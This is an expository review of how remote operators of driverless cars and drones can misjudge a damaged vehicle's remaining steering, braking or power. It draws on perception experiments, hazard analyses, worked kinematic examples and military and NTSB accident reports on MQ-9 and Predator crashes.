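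The safety engineer Philip Koopman warns in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that a part's safety rating may assume a human driver will manage its malfunctions. If a company puts such a part into a driverless vehicle, the vehicle's automation must manage them instead.

Koopman's argument is about the automation, but it also applies to remote operators. A carmaker that expected the driver to notice a soft brake pedal had less reason to fit a sensor that would report one, so a remote operator, who can't feel the pedal, may not learn of the fault.

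An operator may not learn of a fault even when the software has detected it. In the system that Hoffmann and Diermeyer analysed, the operator receives only camera images, the speed and the steering angle, and a loss of brake pressure changes none of these until somebody brakes. Something similar happened to the crew aboard Air France flight 447. *Flight Envelope Information-Augmented Display for Enhanced Pilot Situation Awareness* attributes the crash to automation that had detected inconsistent sensor readings but did not clearly disclose them until the autopilot disconnected.

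An alarm may name only the failed component, not how its failure affects the vehicle's motion. "Rear right drive fault" and "front right steering fault" look equally serious in a list of messages. But in the swerve that Stolte and colleagues simulated, the first kind of fault made little difference, while the second could put the car metres off its path. To judge which is more serious, the operator would have to know how this car distributes work among its wheels, at what angle the wheel has stuck and what the next manoeuvre requires.

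### Judging a vehicle from pictures

Drivers notice many faults through sound, vibration and the forces on their bodies. Hoffmann and Diermeyer list information in the wrong form, such as a picture of something a driver would normally feel, as one reason an operator's mental model becomes outdated (CF-5). *Perceiving Aperture Widths During Teleoperation* (Butler, 2008) describes a related problem with rescue robots. People walking through a place judge its scale partly from their eye height and their sense of balance, which registers their movement. An operator at a screen sees the place from the height of the robot's camera and does not feel the robot move.

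Psychologists have tested how well people judge what a remote robot can do by asking them whether it would fit through a gap, though the robots in these experiments had not failed. In a 2006 experiment that Butler describes, Fune, Moore and colleagues placed a camera at three different heights on a robot. Participants watched the video as the robot approached an opening and said whether it could pass without touching the sides. The robot needed a gap of 58.0 centimetres. On average, participants accepted gaps as narrow as 47.8 centimetres with the lowest camera and about 51 centimetres with the two higher ones, so they would have sent the robot into openings 7 to 10 centimetres too narrow.

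People who can see the robot directly seem to make the opposite mistake. In another experiment that Butler reports, Moore found that participants with a direct view rejected gaps slightly wider than the robot needed, while those who relied on the camera again accepted gaps that were too narrow. The same person may therefore be more cautious when standing beside the vehicle than when watching it on a screen.

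Butler tested whether seeing the front of the robot in the video helps people judge the width of an opening. Thirty-two students each watched 60 videos and moved a marker to show how wide they thought each opening was. Those who couldn't see any of the robot judged the openings to be slightly wider. It made no difference whether the video showed the robot moving. This is surprising, because participants in an earlier experiment couldn't judge the width when a cover over the screen hid the movement.

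With better equipment, operators still judge that a vehicle will fit through gaps that are too narrow for it. In *Distance Estimation in a Telepresence Scenario Using a 360° Monoscopic Camera* (Weidensager, Brade and colleagues, 2026), 16 people wore a headset that showed live video from a vehicle 60 centimetres wide. Each person judged four times whether the vehicle would fit through each of five gaps. They said it would fit through the 56-centimetre gap in 40 of 64 judgements, and said it would not fit through the 65-centimetre gap in only three of 64.

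Weidensager and colleagues say this is consistent with earlier work, including *Perception of Robot Passability With Direct Line of Sight and Teleoperation* (Moore, Gomer and colleagues, 2009). They suspect that their camera, at 1 metre, was too low. *A Waist-Mounted Interface for Mobile Viewpoint-Height Transformation Affecting Spatial Perception* reviews research that supports this explanation, in which changing people's eye height changed which openings and barriers they thought they could pass.

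The headset could also display a grid to help operators judge distances. The grid gave no consistent benefit, but 11 of the 16 participants thought it had helped them. Weidensager and colleagues worry that it created false confidence, which would be worse than having no grid if it made operators less inclined to stop and check.

This may apply only partly to failed vehicles, because a weak brake doesn't make a car wider, and fitting through a gap is not the same as being able to steer through it. But some failures do increase the width a vehicle needs. If damaged steering lets a vehicle wander 20 centimetres to either side of its path, it needs a gap 40 centimetres wider than before. The operator can't see that margin in the picture and has to add it to an estimate that was probably already too optimistic.

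### Compensation that hides the loss

Software that compensates for a fault can hide signs that an operator might have noticed. Suppose a healthy six-rotor drone hovers with its motors at 60% of full power, and damage to one blade raises this to 85%. The operator sees the drone hover in the same place on screen in both cases, but its reserve has shrunk from 40% of full power to 15%. If holding position in a gust takes another 20%, the damaged drone begins to drift or sink, while a healthy one would stay in place.

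The operator could have known this from the motor power but not from the drone's motion. Similarly, an airliner's motion doesn't show that its stabiliser is misplaced until the elevators correcting for it reach the end of their travel.

Ackerman and colleagues, from the University of Illinois and NASA, describe one of the main problems with automating cockpit tasks. After a failure, automation may disguise the true state of the aircraft. Its designers had normal conditions in mind, so it then often disengages when conditions become abnormal. The crew loses its help when the aircraft is hardest to fly, and the change of control can itself disturb the aircraft.

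Some automation also changes the pilot's commands. Ackerman and colleagues designed a display for a system that overrides the pilot when the aircraft is about to leave its safe flight envelope. Without such a display, pilots have to infer from their ordinary instruments or an alert that the software has overridden them. A pilot who asks for 30° of bank and gets 20° might reasonably blame the wind, a damaged control surface or the software. If the software limited the bank, blaming the wind or damage would give the pilot a wrong idea of what the aircraft can still do.

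Hiding a fault from the operator causes no harm until a command requires more than the remaining actuators can do.

This evidence comes from aircraft with crews aboard, who can feel vibration and unusual movement even while the automation is compensating for a fault. A remote operator would probably find such a fault harder to notice, though Ackerman and colleagues did not test this.

### Handovers and unlike vehicles

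Information about a fault can also be lost when control is handed over. Ackerman and colleagues cite American Eagle flight 4184, which crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, after the automation returned control to the pilots in icing conditions without indicating the current limits for safe control or recovery.

Knowledge of a fault can also be lost when one operator takes over from another. An operator who spends ten minutes guiding a car may learn that it pulls to one side and allow for this without thinking much about it. If they don't write it down, the next operator will start out assuming that the car steers normally. At a centre where each new request goes to whoever is free, as at Waymo, the next operator could take over only minutes later. The new request might be about a blocked lane, which would give the operator no particular reason to ask about the steering.

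Operators who work with several kinds of vehicle may also misjudge a failure because the same message can have different consequences in different vehicles. Hoffmann and Diermeyer had this difficulty in mind with CF-6. An operator who has seen several cars lose one steering motor and drive on normally, because the other could do all the work, may come to regard the message "steering motor A failed" as a nuisance. That belief is reasonable for those cars but wrong for a type whose second motor is too weak to steer the car alone.

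### Habits from healthy vehicles

Operators mostly drive working vehicles, so they learn how working vehicles behave. Hoffmann and Diermeyer explain the effect of practice with a model by the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who divided skilled behaviour into three levels. A driver who keeps a car in its lane without thinking is using a skill. A driver who brakes when the brake lights of the car ahead come on is applying a stored rule. A driver who meets something unfamiliar has to reason from what they know, which takes much longer.

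Operators with too little practice are slow because they have to reason about things that an experienced driver does automatically (CF-25), but the wrong kind of practice teaches operators wrong rules (CF-26). An experienced operator may also end up with a wrong rule when a vehicle fails. For example, "Start braking at the second lamp post" may be an excellent rule for a depot road until the brakes lose half their strength. The operator then has to notice that the familiar rule no longer applies, which is difficult if the road looks the same.

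Rea and Young (2023) found, in *It's not what you think*, that a few minutes of driving often doesn't correct a false belief. Their participants steered a small telepresence robot round an obstacle course from another room. Each person drove what they thought were three different prototypes, with a practice lap and two recorded laps for each. The researchers used the same robot every time, disconnecting it between rounds and pretending to swap it for another.

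In one study, 21 people drove three identical robots whose data sheets listed different ratings for balance, toughness, motor power and traction. After more than half an hour of driving, participants still hadn't realized the robots were the same, and they rated them differently for speed, weight, power and safety. One said the supposedly riskiest robot was quicker and that "I felt like the wind". The participants' ratings didn't follow the sheets exactly, since they ranked the middle robot, rather than the supposedly safest one, as the slowest.

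Their beliefs had no measurable effect on how they drove. The average number of collisions was between 5.4 and 6.0 for all three supposed robots.

In another study, Rea and Young changed the stiffness of the joystick and told 22 people that the difference came from each robot's physical design. Participants thought the robot with the stiff joystick was safer and more durable, and they had 42% fewer collisions with it than with the loose one. To check whether the stiff joystick was simply easier to use, Rea and Young repeated the study with 18 new people and told them the truth. The difference in collisions disappeared, and if anything participants did slightly worse with the stiff joystick. This suggests that the first group's beliefs about the robots had affected their driving.

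Comparing the studies, Rea and Young suspect that the misleading introduction made people drive worse with the loose joystick rather than better with the stiff one, but they warn that comparisons between separate studies are unreliable. The evidence that false beliefs persist after people have driven is therefore much stronger than the evidence that those beliefs affect how they drive.

The people who knew the truth still thought the robot was heavier and more durable when the joystick was stiff. In remote driving, the operator's desk produces the forces in the controls, so they may feel exactly the same after the vehicle's steering has failed. An operator could take a firm, well-centred steering wheel as a sign that the car is working properly.

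Experience may still help operators. Participants in these studies had no real difference to discover, and they would have had more to notice if a robot had suddenly taken twice as long to stop. Comparing the robots in the questionnaires may also have encouraged them to look for contrasts.

Butler describes a 1987 experiment in which people's abilities did change. The psychologist Leonard Mark attached blocks 10 centimetres thick to people's feet and asked them to judge the highest seat they could sit on. At first they answered as if they were still their normal height. Their answers moved towards the correct value over repeated trials, probably because they could walk around on the blocks between trials. A remote operator can learn a damaged vehicle's new limits in a similar way, but only by giving it commands.

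## How a wrong belief becomes an unsafe command

The kind of command partly determines how much harm a wrong belief about a vehicle can do and how soon the operator finds out. An operator steering remotely can see within a second or two that the car is not turning as it should, but one who clicks "proceed" may be helping another car by the time this one reaches a corner it can't take. The evidence on this concerns remote supervision of road vehicles and consists of hazard analyses, a survey of control methods and expert ratings, not observations of operators commanding damaged cars.

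### From the steering wheel to a single click

*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways to control a vehicle remotely. In the most direct method, the operator's steering and pedal inputs go straight to the vehicle over a mobile network. The operator has to assume that a given turn of the wheel produces a given curve and a given push on the brake pedal produces a given deceleration. If the operator requests a sharper turn than the steering can deliver, the steering saturates, meaning it stays at its limit. In a car whose front wheels can turn only 10°, requests for 10° and 25° produce the same curve. In a variant called shared control, software on the vehicle overrides inputs that would cause a collision or take the car off the road, but it may do so too late if its calculations are based on fully working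 brakes.

Operators can also send the vehicle a path to follow, with a speed for each part. If a curve in the path is too tight, the car runs wide. In one design that Majstorović and colleagues review, the operator sends segments several metres long, and the car stops at the end of the last one unless another has arrived. This protects against a lost link, but it relies on the brakes. Suppose a segment requires the car to brake from 5 m/s to a stop at 4 m/s², which takes about 3 metres. If the brakes can manage only 2 m/s², the car needs about 6 metres and stops about 3 metres beyond the end of the path.

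With waypoints, the operator clicks on a few points in a camera image or on a map, and the vehicle plans its own route along them, deviating somewhat if necessary. The operator only has to assume that a passable route exists near those points. If the vehicle's software has a correct model of the damage, it can choose a wider curve, or stop if there is no room for one. Without such a model, it plans for an undamaged car, and the car runs wide just as it would on a path drawn by the operator.

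The vehicle can also propose the paths itself. An algorithm generates many candidates, groups similar ones and shows the operator the best of each group. An operator who picks one assumes that the vehicle can follow any path on the list. If the software's model of the steering is out of date, every path may be too tight for the vehicle to follow.

Some operators correct what the vehicle perceives instead of telling it where to go. For example, if the vehicle detects an object that isn't there, the operator might draw a polygon around it and mark the area as free. This correction may set the vehicle moving, so the operator is also assuming that it is fit to drive, even though the task doesn't seem to involve the brakes or steering.

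Simple orders such as "proceed" and "pull over" specify the least about what the vehicle will have to do. Pulling over might require a gentle drift to the right, or a sharp turn and a stop on a slope. Waymo's tool for making a stopped car creep forward is easier to judge because it would move the car only a short distance, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). At 2 mph, even brakes that slow the car at only 1 m/s² would stop it in about 40 centimetres. Stuck steering would be a bigger problem, since the car might creep further into traffic.

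Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, asked eight experts from research and industry to rate six kinds of command in five traffic situations, such as an unmapped construction site. Two of the questions were how much risk an operator's mistake would create, and how well the operator could judge a critical situation and take countermeasures. The averaged ratings gave these rankings, with 1 the best:

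| Kind of command | Least risk from a mistake | Best control of the situation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and pedals | 6 | 1 |
| Steering and pedals, with software overrides | 4 | 2 |
| Path with speeds | 5 | 4 |
| Waypoints | 2 | 3 |
| Choice among proposed paths | 1 | 5 |
| Correction of what the vehicle perceives | 3 | 6 |

The experts reasoned that an operator who does less can do less damage. However, the operator usually can't change the last three kinds of command after sending them. For the last two, the experts assumed that the operator could sometimes disconnect immediately, in which case nobody would be watching if the car ran wide.

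These rankings may not hold for damaged cars. Brecht and colleagues considered mistakes such as clicking the wrong button or drawing a line inaccurately, but an operator with a false belief may draw exactly the line they intended. The researchers also left out actuator failures, reasoning that a remote operator can't continue the trip after one. In the Californian figures they used, actuators accounted for 137 of the 2,629 times an automated driving system disengaged.

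Hoffmann and Diermeyer are more optimistic and suggest that an operator could drive a stranded vehicle to a repair centre. In any case, a company can stop operators from controlling broken cars only if it knows which cars are broken. A car with an undetected steering fault may stop at a construction site and send a request for help with the lane markings, and the operator will send it a path as usual.

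### A curve that the car can't follow

Suppose this happens to the example car with the 2.9-metre wheelbase. Its front wheels can now turn only 10°, so its tightest turn has a radius of 16.4 metres, but the operator doesn't know this. A lorry has broken down across the road, and the operator draws a path around it with a 12-metre radius, to be driven at 3 m/s (about 11 km/h). The path requires a steering angle of 13.6°, which is less than half of what a car without the fault can reach, so the operator has no reason to think it demanding.

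The car turns its wheels to 10° and follows the wider circle. On a circle of radius *R*, a car that has travelled a distance *s* has moved sideways by

*R* (1 − cos(*s* / *R*))

with the angle in radians. For a point midway between the rear wheels, this gives:

| Distance travelled | Sideways movement on the drawn path | Actual sideways movement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.66 m | 0.48 m | 0.18 m |
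| 6 m | 1.47 m | 1.08 m | 0.39 m |
| 8 m | 2.57 m | 1.91 m | 0.66 m |
| 10 m | 3.93 m | 2.95 m | 0.98 m |

An operator could easily miss an error of 18 centimetres on video. Suppose they notice it after the car has travelled 10 metres, when the error is nearly a metre. The video takes 0.15 seconds to reach them, about the median delay that Waymo reports. They take one second to react, and their command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. In those 1.3 seconds the car travels another 3.9 metres.

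Steering harder has no effect because the wheels are already at their limit, so only braking can help. After the error becomes obvious, the car travels 3.9 metres before the brakes come on and another 1.1 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it needs 5 metres to stop. If the lorry is 6 metres away along the car's actual path when the error becomes obvious, the car stops about a metre short of it. If the lorry is 4.5 metres away, the car hits it at about 2 m/s, and if it is less than 3.9 metres away, the car hits it before the brakes come on.

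An operator who still believes the steering is healthy may try a tighter curve before braking, so the wrong belief can spoil the correction as well as the original command. If they need another 1.3 seconds to see that the tighter curve hasn't worked, the car travels a further 3.9 metres, and by then it is probably too late to brake.

The damaged car might have got round the lorry. It needs 10.7 metres of road ahead to move 3.93 metres sideways, but the drawn path allows only 8.9 metres for this. An operator who knew about the fault could have started the turn 1.8 metres earlier.

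### Commands that leave no margin

Suppose the operator draws a curve with a radius of 17 metres. The damaged car can follow it by steering at 9.7°, close to its limit of 10°, and on the screen it looks the same as a healthy car with 20° in reserve. But if a sloping road surface pushes the damaged car outwards, it can hardly steer back. Turning its wheels to the limit moves it only 9 centimetres further inwards over the next 10 metres, while a healthy car that steers to 13.6° moves more than a metre.

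The same thing can happen with range. The example drone can fly only 3 km into a 10 m/s wind. If an operator sends it to a landing site 2.9 km upwind, it arrives with 20 seconds of charge left, as long as the wind doesn't strengthen and the site is clear.

The operator can discover the problem if the vehicle runs wide, stops or rejects a command. But when the vehicle can only just carry out a command, the result looks like a success. Ten completed 17-metre curves, for example, would each seem to confirm that the steering is fine.

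### When caution is the hazard

Each of the four kinds of unsafe control action can result from undue pessimism as well as from undue optimism:

| Unsafe command | Operator thinks the car is healthier than it is | Operator thinks the car is more damaged than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Doesn't stop the car before a hairpin bend that it can't take | Leaves the car blocking a fire station when it could drive away |
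| Given | Draws a curve that is too tight | Orders a stop in a live lane with a lay-by within reach |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Releases the parking brake on a slope before testing the main brakes | Brakes long before a junction, with another car close behind |
| Held for the wrong time | Stops braking while the car is still too fast | Keeps the car at walking pace along a fast road |

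An operator who thinks the brakes are weaker than they are may brake too early or too hard, and Hoffmann and Diermeyer list both as unsafe when there is a vehicle behind. A needless stop can also be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues argue that stopping without considering the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

*Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues, 2022) models a fleet in which an empty car with a fault that isn't critical to safety can drive itself to the maintenance centre under restrictions, such as a lower speed and no highways. A car that has lost a safety-critical system has to wait for a recovery team. An operator who confuses the two cases may leave a usable car blocking a street for an hour or send a dangerous one across the city.

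*Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, by Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024), rates a stranded vehicle as a medium-severity outcome. That seems reasonable for one car in a quiet street, but Ma and colleagues add that several cars stopping near a hospital or on an evacuation route could endanger lives.

### Fleets, dispatchers and timing

Ma and colleagues studied an imaginary fleet of 100 to 300 robotaxis whose remote operators can send waypoints and instructions but can't drive the vehicles themselves. They broke each phase of a trip into a sequence of events and worked out how each event could go wrong and who could cause it. They identified 43 hazards and 912 failures that could contribute to them.

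One hazard is that the operator fails to send the correct fallback command, which should bring a car in trouble to a safe stop or send it for repair. This hazard received the highest of five risk ratings for moving cars, with or without passengers. Several misjudgements of the car's remaining manoeuvrability could contribute to it. The operator may fail to work out whether the car has a fault, can continue, can manage restricted driving or can reach a stable stop.

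The rating reflects how bad the result could be more than how often it would happen. Ma and colleagues had no data on frequencies and deliberately erred toward overestimating the risks. They gave the top rating to ten of the 20 hazards they list for remote operation.

The car is supposed to detect and handle its own problems, and the operator steps in if it fails to. Ma and colleagues' model implies that one missed fault can defeat both protections, because both depend heavily on the car's self-diagnosis. They also question whether companies that buy robotaxis from a developer will know enough about the hardware and software to run them safely. If the companies don't, their training may give operators an incomplete picture of the car.

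Further problems can arise when several people and programs command the same vehicle. Kamaraj, Domeyer and Lee (2021), in *Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation*, applied STPA to two control loops that connect remote drivers, dispatchers and the vehicle's automation. They found mismatched mental models, a familiar problem in remote operation, as well as poorly synchronised and misaligned control, which they describe as novel.

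Both of the newer problems could arise after a vehicle fails. Control is poorly synchronised if, for example, a dispatcher sends a car onto a fast road just as the remote driver discovers that its brakes are weak. The order was reasonable given how the car appeared a minute earlier. Control is misaligned if a dragging brake pulls the car to the right and the software and the driver both steer left to correct it. Either correction would be right by itself, but together they send the car too far left.

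Handing over control can go wrong before anyone steers. The University of York's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* analyses the messages that pass control of a vehicle between a fleet control system and a remote operator. An unintended request for control may lead to a hazard, although a lost request does not do so directly. If the vehicle has a fault, the unintended request could give control to someone who knows nothing about its condition.

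Network delay makes vehicle faults harder to recognise. Hoffmann and Diermeyer cite research in which a varying delay impaired remote driving more than a constant one. A weak steering motor that turns the wheels slowly can look much like a slow network, since the car responds late in both cases. An operator who blames the network may wait for the car to turn when they should be braking.

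## Accidents with remotely piloted aircraft

Military and government investigations of drone crashes contain the most detailed public evidence of what remote operators believed about a damaged vehicle and what they commanded it to do. Most concern the MQ-9 Reaper, which its manufacturer calls the Predator B, and its smaller predecessor, the MQ-1 Predator. A Reaper crew is usually a pilot and a sensor operator, who runs the cameras. One crew near the runway launches and lands the aircraft over a direct radio link, and another, often in the United States, flies the rest of the mission by satellite. The ground stations record the aircraft's data and the operators' inputs, so investigators can often compare what a crew believed with what its screens showed and what the aircraft could still do.

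### One generator out of two

On 3 September 2023, a crew in Ohio was flying an MQ-9 back to its base in Africa when the electrical system malfunctioned. The pilot correctly diagnosed a failed starter-generator. The crew then lost the aircraft, although it could have flown home, according to *New Report*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the Air Force's investigation.

This MQ-9 had two independent sources of electricity. The starter-generator powered equipment such as the satellite link, and a separate alternator powered the electronics needed for flight. After a starter-generator failure, a battery keeps the satellite link working for a while. Before the battery runs out, the crew should send the aircraft an emergency mission, a stored route it follows home by itself. The launch crew can then take over by direct radio and land it.

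The pilot didn't run the checklist properly and calculated the remaining flight time as if both sources had failed. In effect, the pilot confused how long the crew could control the aircraft with how long it could stay in the air. An operations supervisor then told the pilot to reset the generator, which crews should try only if they have judged the aircraft unrecoverable. The supervisor was the only person speaking to the launch crew and the air operations centre, so the confusion spread to them.

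The crew first decided to crash-land the aircraft at a forward base. The supervisor had the pilot climb and lower the landing gear, which slowed the aircraft and made it less likely to reach the base on the power they thought it had left. They then decided to bring it down in the sea near an American ship instead, and the pilot set it circling there. Shortly afterwards the battery ran out and the crew lost the link. The aircraft had no emergency mission to follow, so it circled for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel.

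Investigators concluded that the crew could have saved the $26.1 million aircraft by sending it the emergency mission at any point before the battery ran out. In STPA terms, the decisive unsafe control action was the failure to send that mission. The aircraft circled for two hours, which disproved the pilot's calculation, but by then nobody could redirect it.

The pilot was inexperienced, knew the electrical system poorly and had already had to repeat training after several checklist errors in a simulator. Inexperience is only part of the explanation, because the supervisor, an evaluator qualified to test other pilots, didn't follow the checklist correctly either.

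On 14 February 2012, both alternators failed on an MQ-1 over Afghanistan, and the aircraft then lost all electrical power and crashed in a field. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mechanical, Human Factors to Blame in Predator Mishap*, the pilot who had taken over to land it did not adequately assess the emergency. Defense Daily adds that the pilot failed to preserve battery power. That is consistent with the pilot believing the aircraft had more time than it did, but these accounts list the pilot's errors without explaining them, so the case is weaker evidence of a false belief.

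### The same failure on an older aircraft

The calculation that led to the loss of the aircraft in 2023 would have been roughly right for an earlier MQ-9. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash in November 2015 explains that the aircraft had no alternator to recharge its batteries in flight, so once the starter-generator failed, it could fly only until the batteries ran out. That left about an hour of flight, whereas the aircraft lost in 2023 could have returned safely after the same failure. A pilot who had learned on the older aircraft could have made the 2023 calculation in good faith.

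The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a crash on 12 December 2014 describes a smaller mistake in the opposite direction by a pilot in South Dakota. The starter-generator failed at about 16:30 GMT. The emergency landing site was 35 minutes away with a tailwind, while the flight home into the wind would have taken about an hour. The crew chose the emergency site and switched off equipment to save power. The battery voltage was still lower than they expected, and they doubted that the battery would keep the satellite link working all the way. At 16:47 they loaded a route to the site and turned the link off.

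Before doing so, the pilot had to decide whether to lower the landing gear. If the battery voltage is too low, lowering the gear can drain the batteries completely and leave the aircraft out of control. The pilot left the gear up, believing there would be enough power to lower it on arrival.

The estimate of the flight time was good. The aircraft flew for 67 minutes after the failure, slightly longer than the batteries' nominal hour. The board's figures imply that it reached the site about 36 minutes after the failure. It then circled for about 20 minutes before the crew there took control, because they first had to load a different version of the control software. The mission commander had not told them which version the aircraft used, and the official guidance did not specifically require the commander to do so. By the time they had control, the voltage was too low to lower the gear safely,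 and their supervisors ordered them to crash the aircraft in the mountains.

The pilot was nearly right about the state of the aircraft, but wrongly assumed that somebody would be ready to take control when it arrived.

In the November 2015 accident, the crew lost the damaged aircraft even though they had judged its condition correctly. The starter-generator failed when the aircraft was 80 minutes from home and 20 minutes from an alternative landing site. The crew completed the emergency checklists and found that the battery had enough power to hand over the aircraft and land it. They then had to wait for the handover, which came about 77 minutes after the failure.

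The crew taking over the MQ-9 had not calibrated their throttle controls for that model. As soon as they took control, the aircraft went into reverse thrust, slowed to about 75 knots (140 km/h) and stalled. It fell some 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in less than a minute. The first crew regained control by satellite, but all three flight-control units had failed. They judged that the aircraft could no longer land and deliberately crashed it in an unpopulated area.

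An operator's mental model therefore has to include the control desk as well as the vehicle. The first crew knew how much power was left, but nobody knew that the same lever position now commanded reverse thrust. The board could not interview the receiving crew, but its conclusion fits the aircraft's motion and a message in which that crew wrote that "all of our detent calibrations were set wrong".

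### Cutting the link at Nogales

The clearest case of an operator relying on something the vehicle could no longer do is a civilian accident. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the Mexican border at night for US Customs and Border Protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, described the sequence of events in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

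The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a control called the condition lever. On the console controlling the aircraft, pushing the lever forward opened the engine's fuel valve, and moving it to the middle closed the valve. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle.

When the pilot's console froze, the pilot moved to the camera operator's console and switched control to it. The checklist required the pilot to match the two consoles' lever positions before switching, but the pilot was in a hurry and did not use the checklist.

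| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | Recorded data shows the engine control in the "stop" position |
| 03:33:01 | A warning appears that the engine is out |
| 03:33:15 | The camera video stops |
| 03:34:11 | The aircraft begins a left turn |
| 03:35:03 | All data and video from the aircraft stop |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

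The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. Besides the engine warning, the display should have shown falling torque and an exhaust temperature warning. An alarm also sounded, but it used the same tone for every fault. A technician in the room thought it meant the backup satellite link had been lost.

The technician recalled the pilot saying that the second console had frozen too. This was plausible, since the station's log listed 16 freezes in less than five months. If they believed it, they mistook a problem with the engine's fuel supply for a console fault.

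The pilot and the technician decided to cut the link. A Predator B that loses contact follows a stored route, and the pilot expected it to climb to 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) and fly a set course until somebody could reconnect. That would have been a reasonable way to deal with a frozen console, but the engine had no fuel, so the aircraft could only glide.

The aircraft could probably have done more while the link was still up. Its engine could restart in flight, normally automatically, as long as the condition lever was in the forward third of its travel. Pushing that lever forward might therefore have saved the aircraft, but this was no longer possible after the link was cut.

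After the engine stopped, the aircraft turned off its backup satellite link to save battery power, and the automatic ignition did not work without that link. The aircraft descended until terrain blocked the direct radio link as well. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, about 17 minutes after the switch between consoles, according to the NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007*.

Even with a working engine, the aircraft might not have climbed as the pilot expected. Another pilot had programmed an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet. The aircraft skips its first climb if it is already above the programmed altitude, and radar last measured it at 10,400 feet as it descended. It would probably have first flown towards a point at 9,000 feet, although later parts of the route had their own altitudes.

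The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. The Predator A has a simpler engine, and its console has no condition lever. The NTSB recommended training pilots in how the aircraft will perform and where it will fly after losing its link. It also asked for a way to restart the engine during a lost-link flight without direct radio contact.

### Healthy engines that seemed to have failed

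Six years later, on 4 April 2012, a pilot in the Seychelles shut down another healthy engine with the same kind of lever. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the crew received a warning about a minute and a half after take-off that the MQ-9's flaps were still extended. The pilot meant to move the flap lever but pulled the condition lever instead, which cut off the fuel.

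Eight seconds later, the sensor operator reported that the engine was out. The pilot turned back towards the runway and declared an emergency, but the recorded data shows no attempt to restart the engine. The crew treated the loss of power as a breakdown, although the pilot's command had caused it and the engine had been working normally.

They then made the opposite mistake about the landing gear, believing it was down when it was still up. To lower it, the pilot had to move a handle, read a message and pull a trigger on the control stick. The pilot moved the handle and announced that the gear was coming down, but did not pull the trigger. "Ready To Lower Landing Gear" stayed on the pilot's display for the rest of the flight, and symbols on both main displays showed that the gear was up. A second pilot, who was helping with speed and height, had seen the handle move and believed that the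 gear was down. The sensor operator kept the camera on the runway and did not use it to check the gear.

The aircraft came in fast, bounced on its belly and skidded along the runway. The pilot said "coming on the brakes", but the brakes work only with the gear extended. The aircraft rose again, passed the end of the runway and crashed into the sea. Until the wreckage came ashore, nobody in the crew realised that the gear had been up. The board found in a simulator that the same approach could have ended in a successful landing with the gear down.

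In both accidents, a person who had just walked in noticed what the crew had missed. At Nogales, an instructor looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions, but the link was already off. In the Seychelles, a technician saw the message about the landing gear when the aircraft was seconds from the runway. Two cases are weak evidence, but the newcomers may have noticed these problems because they had not yet settled on an explanation of what was happening.

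An MQ-9 crew in Africa lost a working aircraft during take-off on 11 February 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*, they were using an automatic take-off system that sets the engine to full power. The checklist also required the pilot to push the throttle to 100%, but the pilot left it at idle. The throttle position had no effect until the pilot switched the automation off 21 seconds after take-off, and thrust then fell towards idle.

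The sensor operator asked why they were climbing so slowly and, when the aircraft began to descend, thought something mechanical had failed. The pilot began to advance the throttle 22 seconds after switching off the automation and reached full power one second before impact. Simulation showed that the aircraft could probably have recovered if the pilot had acted within 18 seconds. The automation had hidden a wrong setting, just as fault-tolerant control can hide a weak actuator, and the crew discovered the problem at a height that left little time to look for the cause.

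### Crews who judged correctly

Some crews have deliberately crashed an aircraft because they understood its condition. Operators from the Ohio squadron that lost another aircraft in 2023 had earlier flown an MQ-1 into an empty mountainside after deciding that they could neither restart its engine nor glide back to base. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they followed the correct procedures. The MQ-1 remained mostly intact, and an Army team removed its sensitive parts and destroyed the rest.

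On 31 August 2025, a damaged wire in the fuel system cut off fuel to an MQ-9's engine over the Middle East. The crew spent more than seven minutes trying to keep the aircraft aloft, according to Task & Purpose, and guided it without power for nearly ten. They judged accurately what it could still reach, which let them choose where it came down. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, they picked an isolated patch of apparently flat land for a forced landing. The landing gear buckled, but American forces were able to retrieve the sensitive equipment before destroying the wreck.

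The decision to crash an MQ-9 into the sea on 4 February 2015 is harder to judge. After a starter-generator failure, the crew circled over international waters while the voltage fell by 0.1 volts every five to ten minutes. A senior commander ordered the crash because nobody could guarantee complete control during a landing. The U.S. Air Force board found that the failure had made a safe landing impossible, but the aircraft was still responding to the pilot's commands when it hit the water.

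The order was probably sound, because an MQ-9 of that period had only its batteries as backup and a loss of control near an airfield could have killed people. But deliberately crashing an aircraft destroys the best evidence of whether it could have landed, so nobody will find out if the crew was too pessimistic. In 2023, the mistake became obvious only because the aircraft kept flying after its operators lost contact with it.

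### Why crash reports give no error rate

The Air Force had ten mishaps involving MQ-9s in the 2023 fiscal year, the most in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Suppose, for illustration, that a false belief about remaining manoeuvrability contributed to four of them. Such a belief would then have contributed to a crash after 10% of serious failures if MQ-9s had 40 that year, or 1% if they had 400. Researchers cannot work out the actual rate from crash reports alone, because the reports leave out most of the failures after which a crew landed safely.

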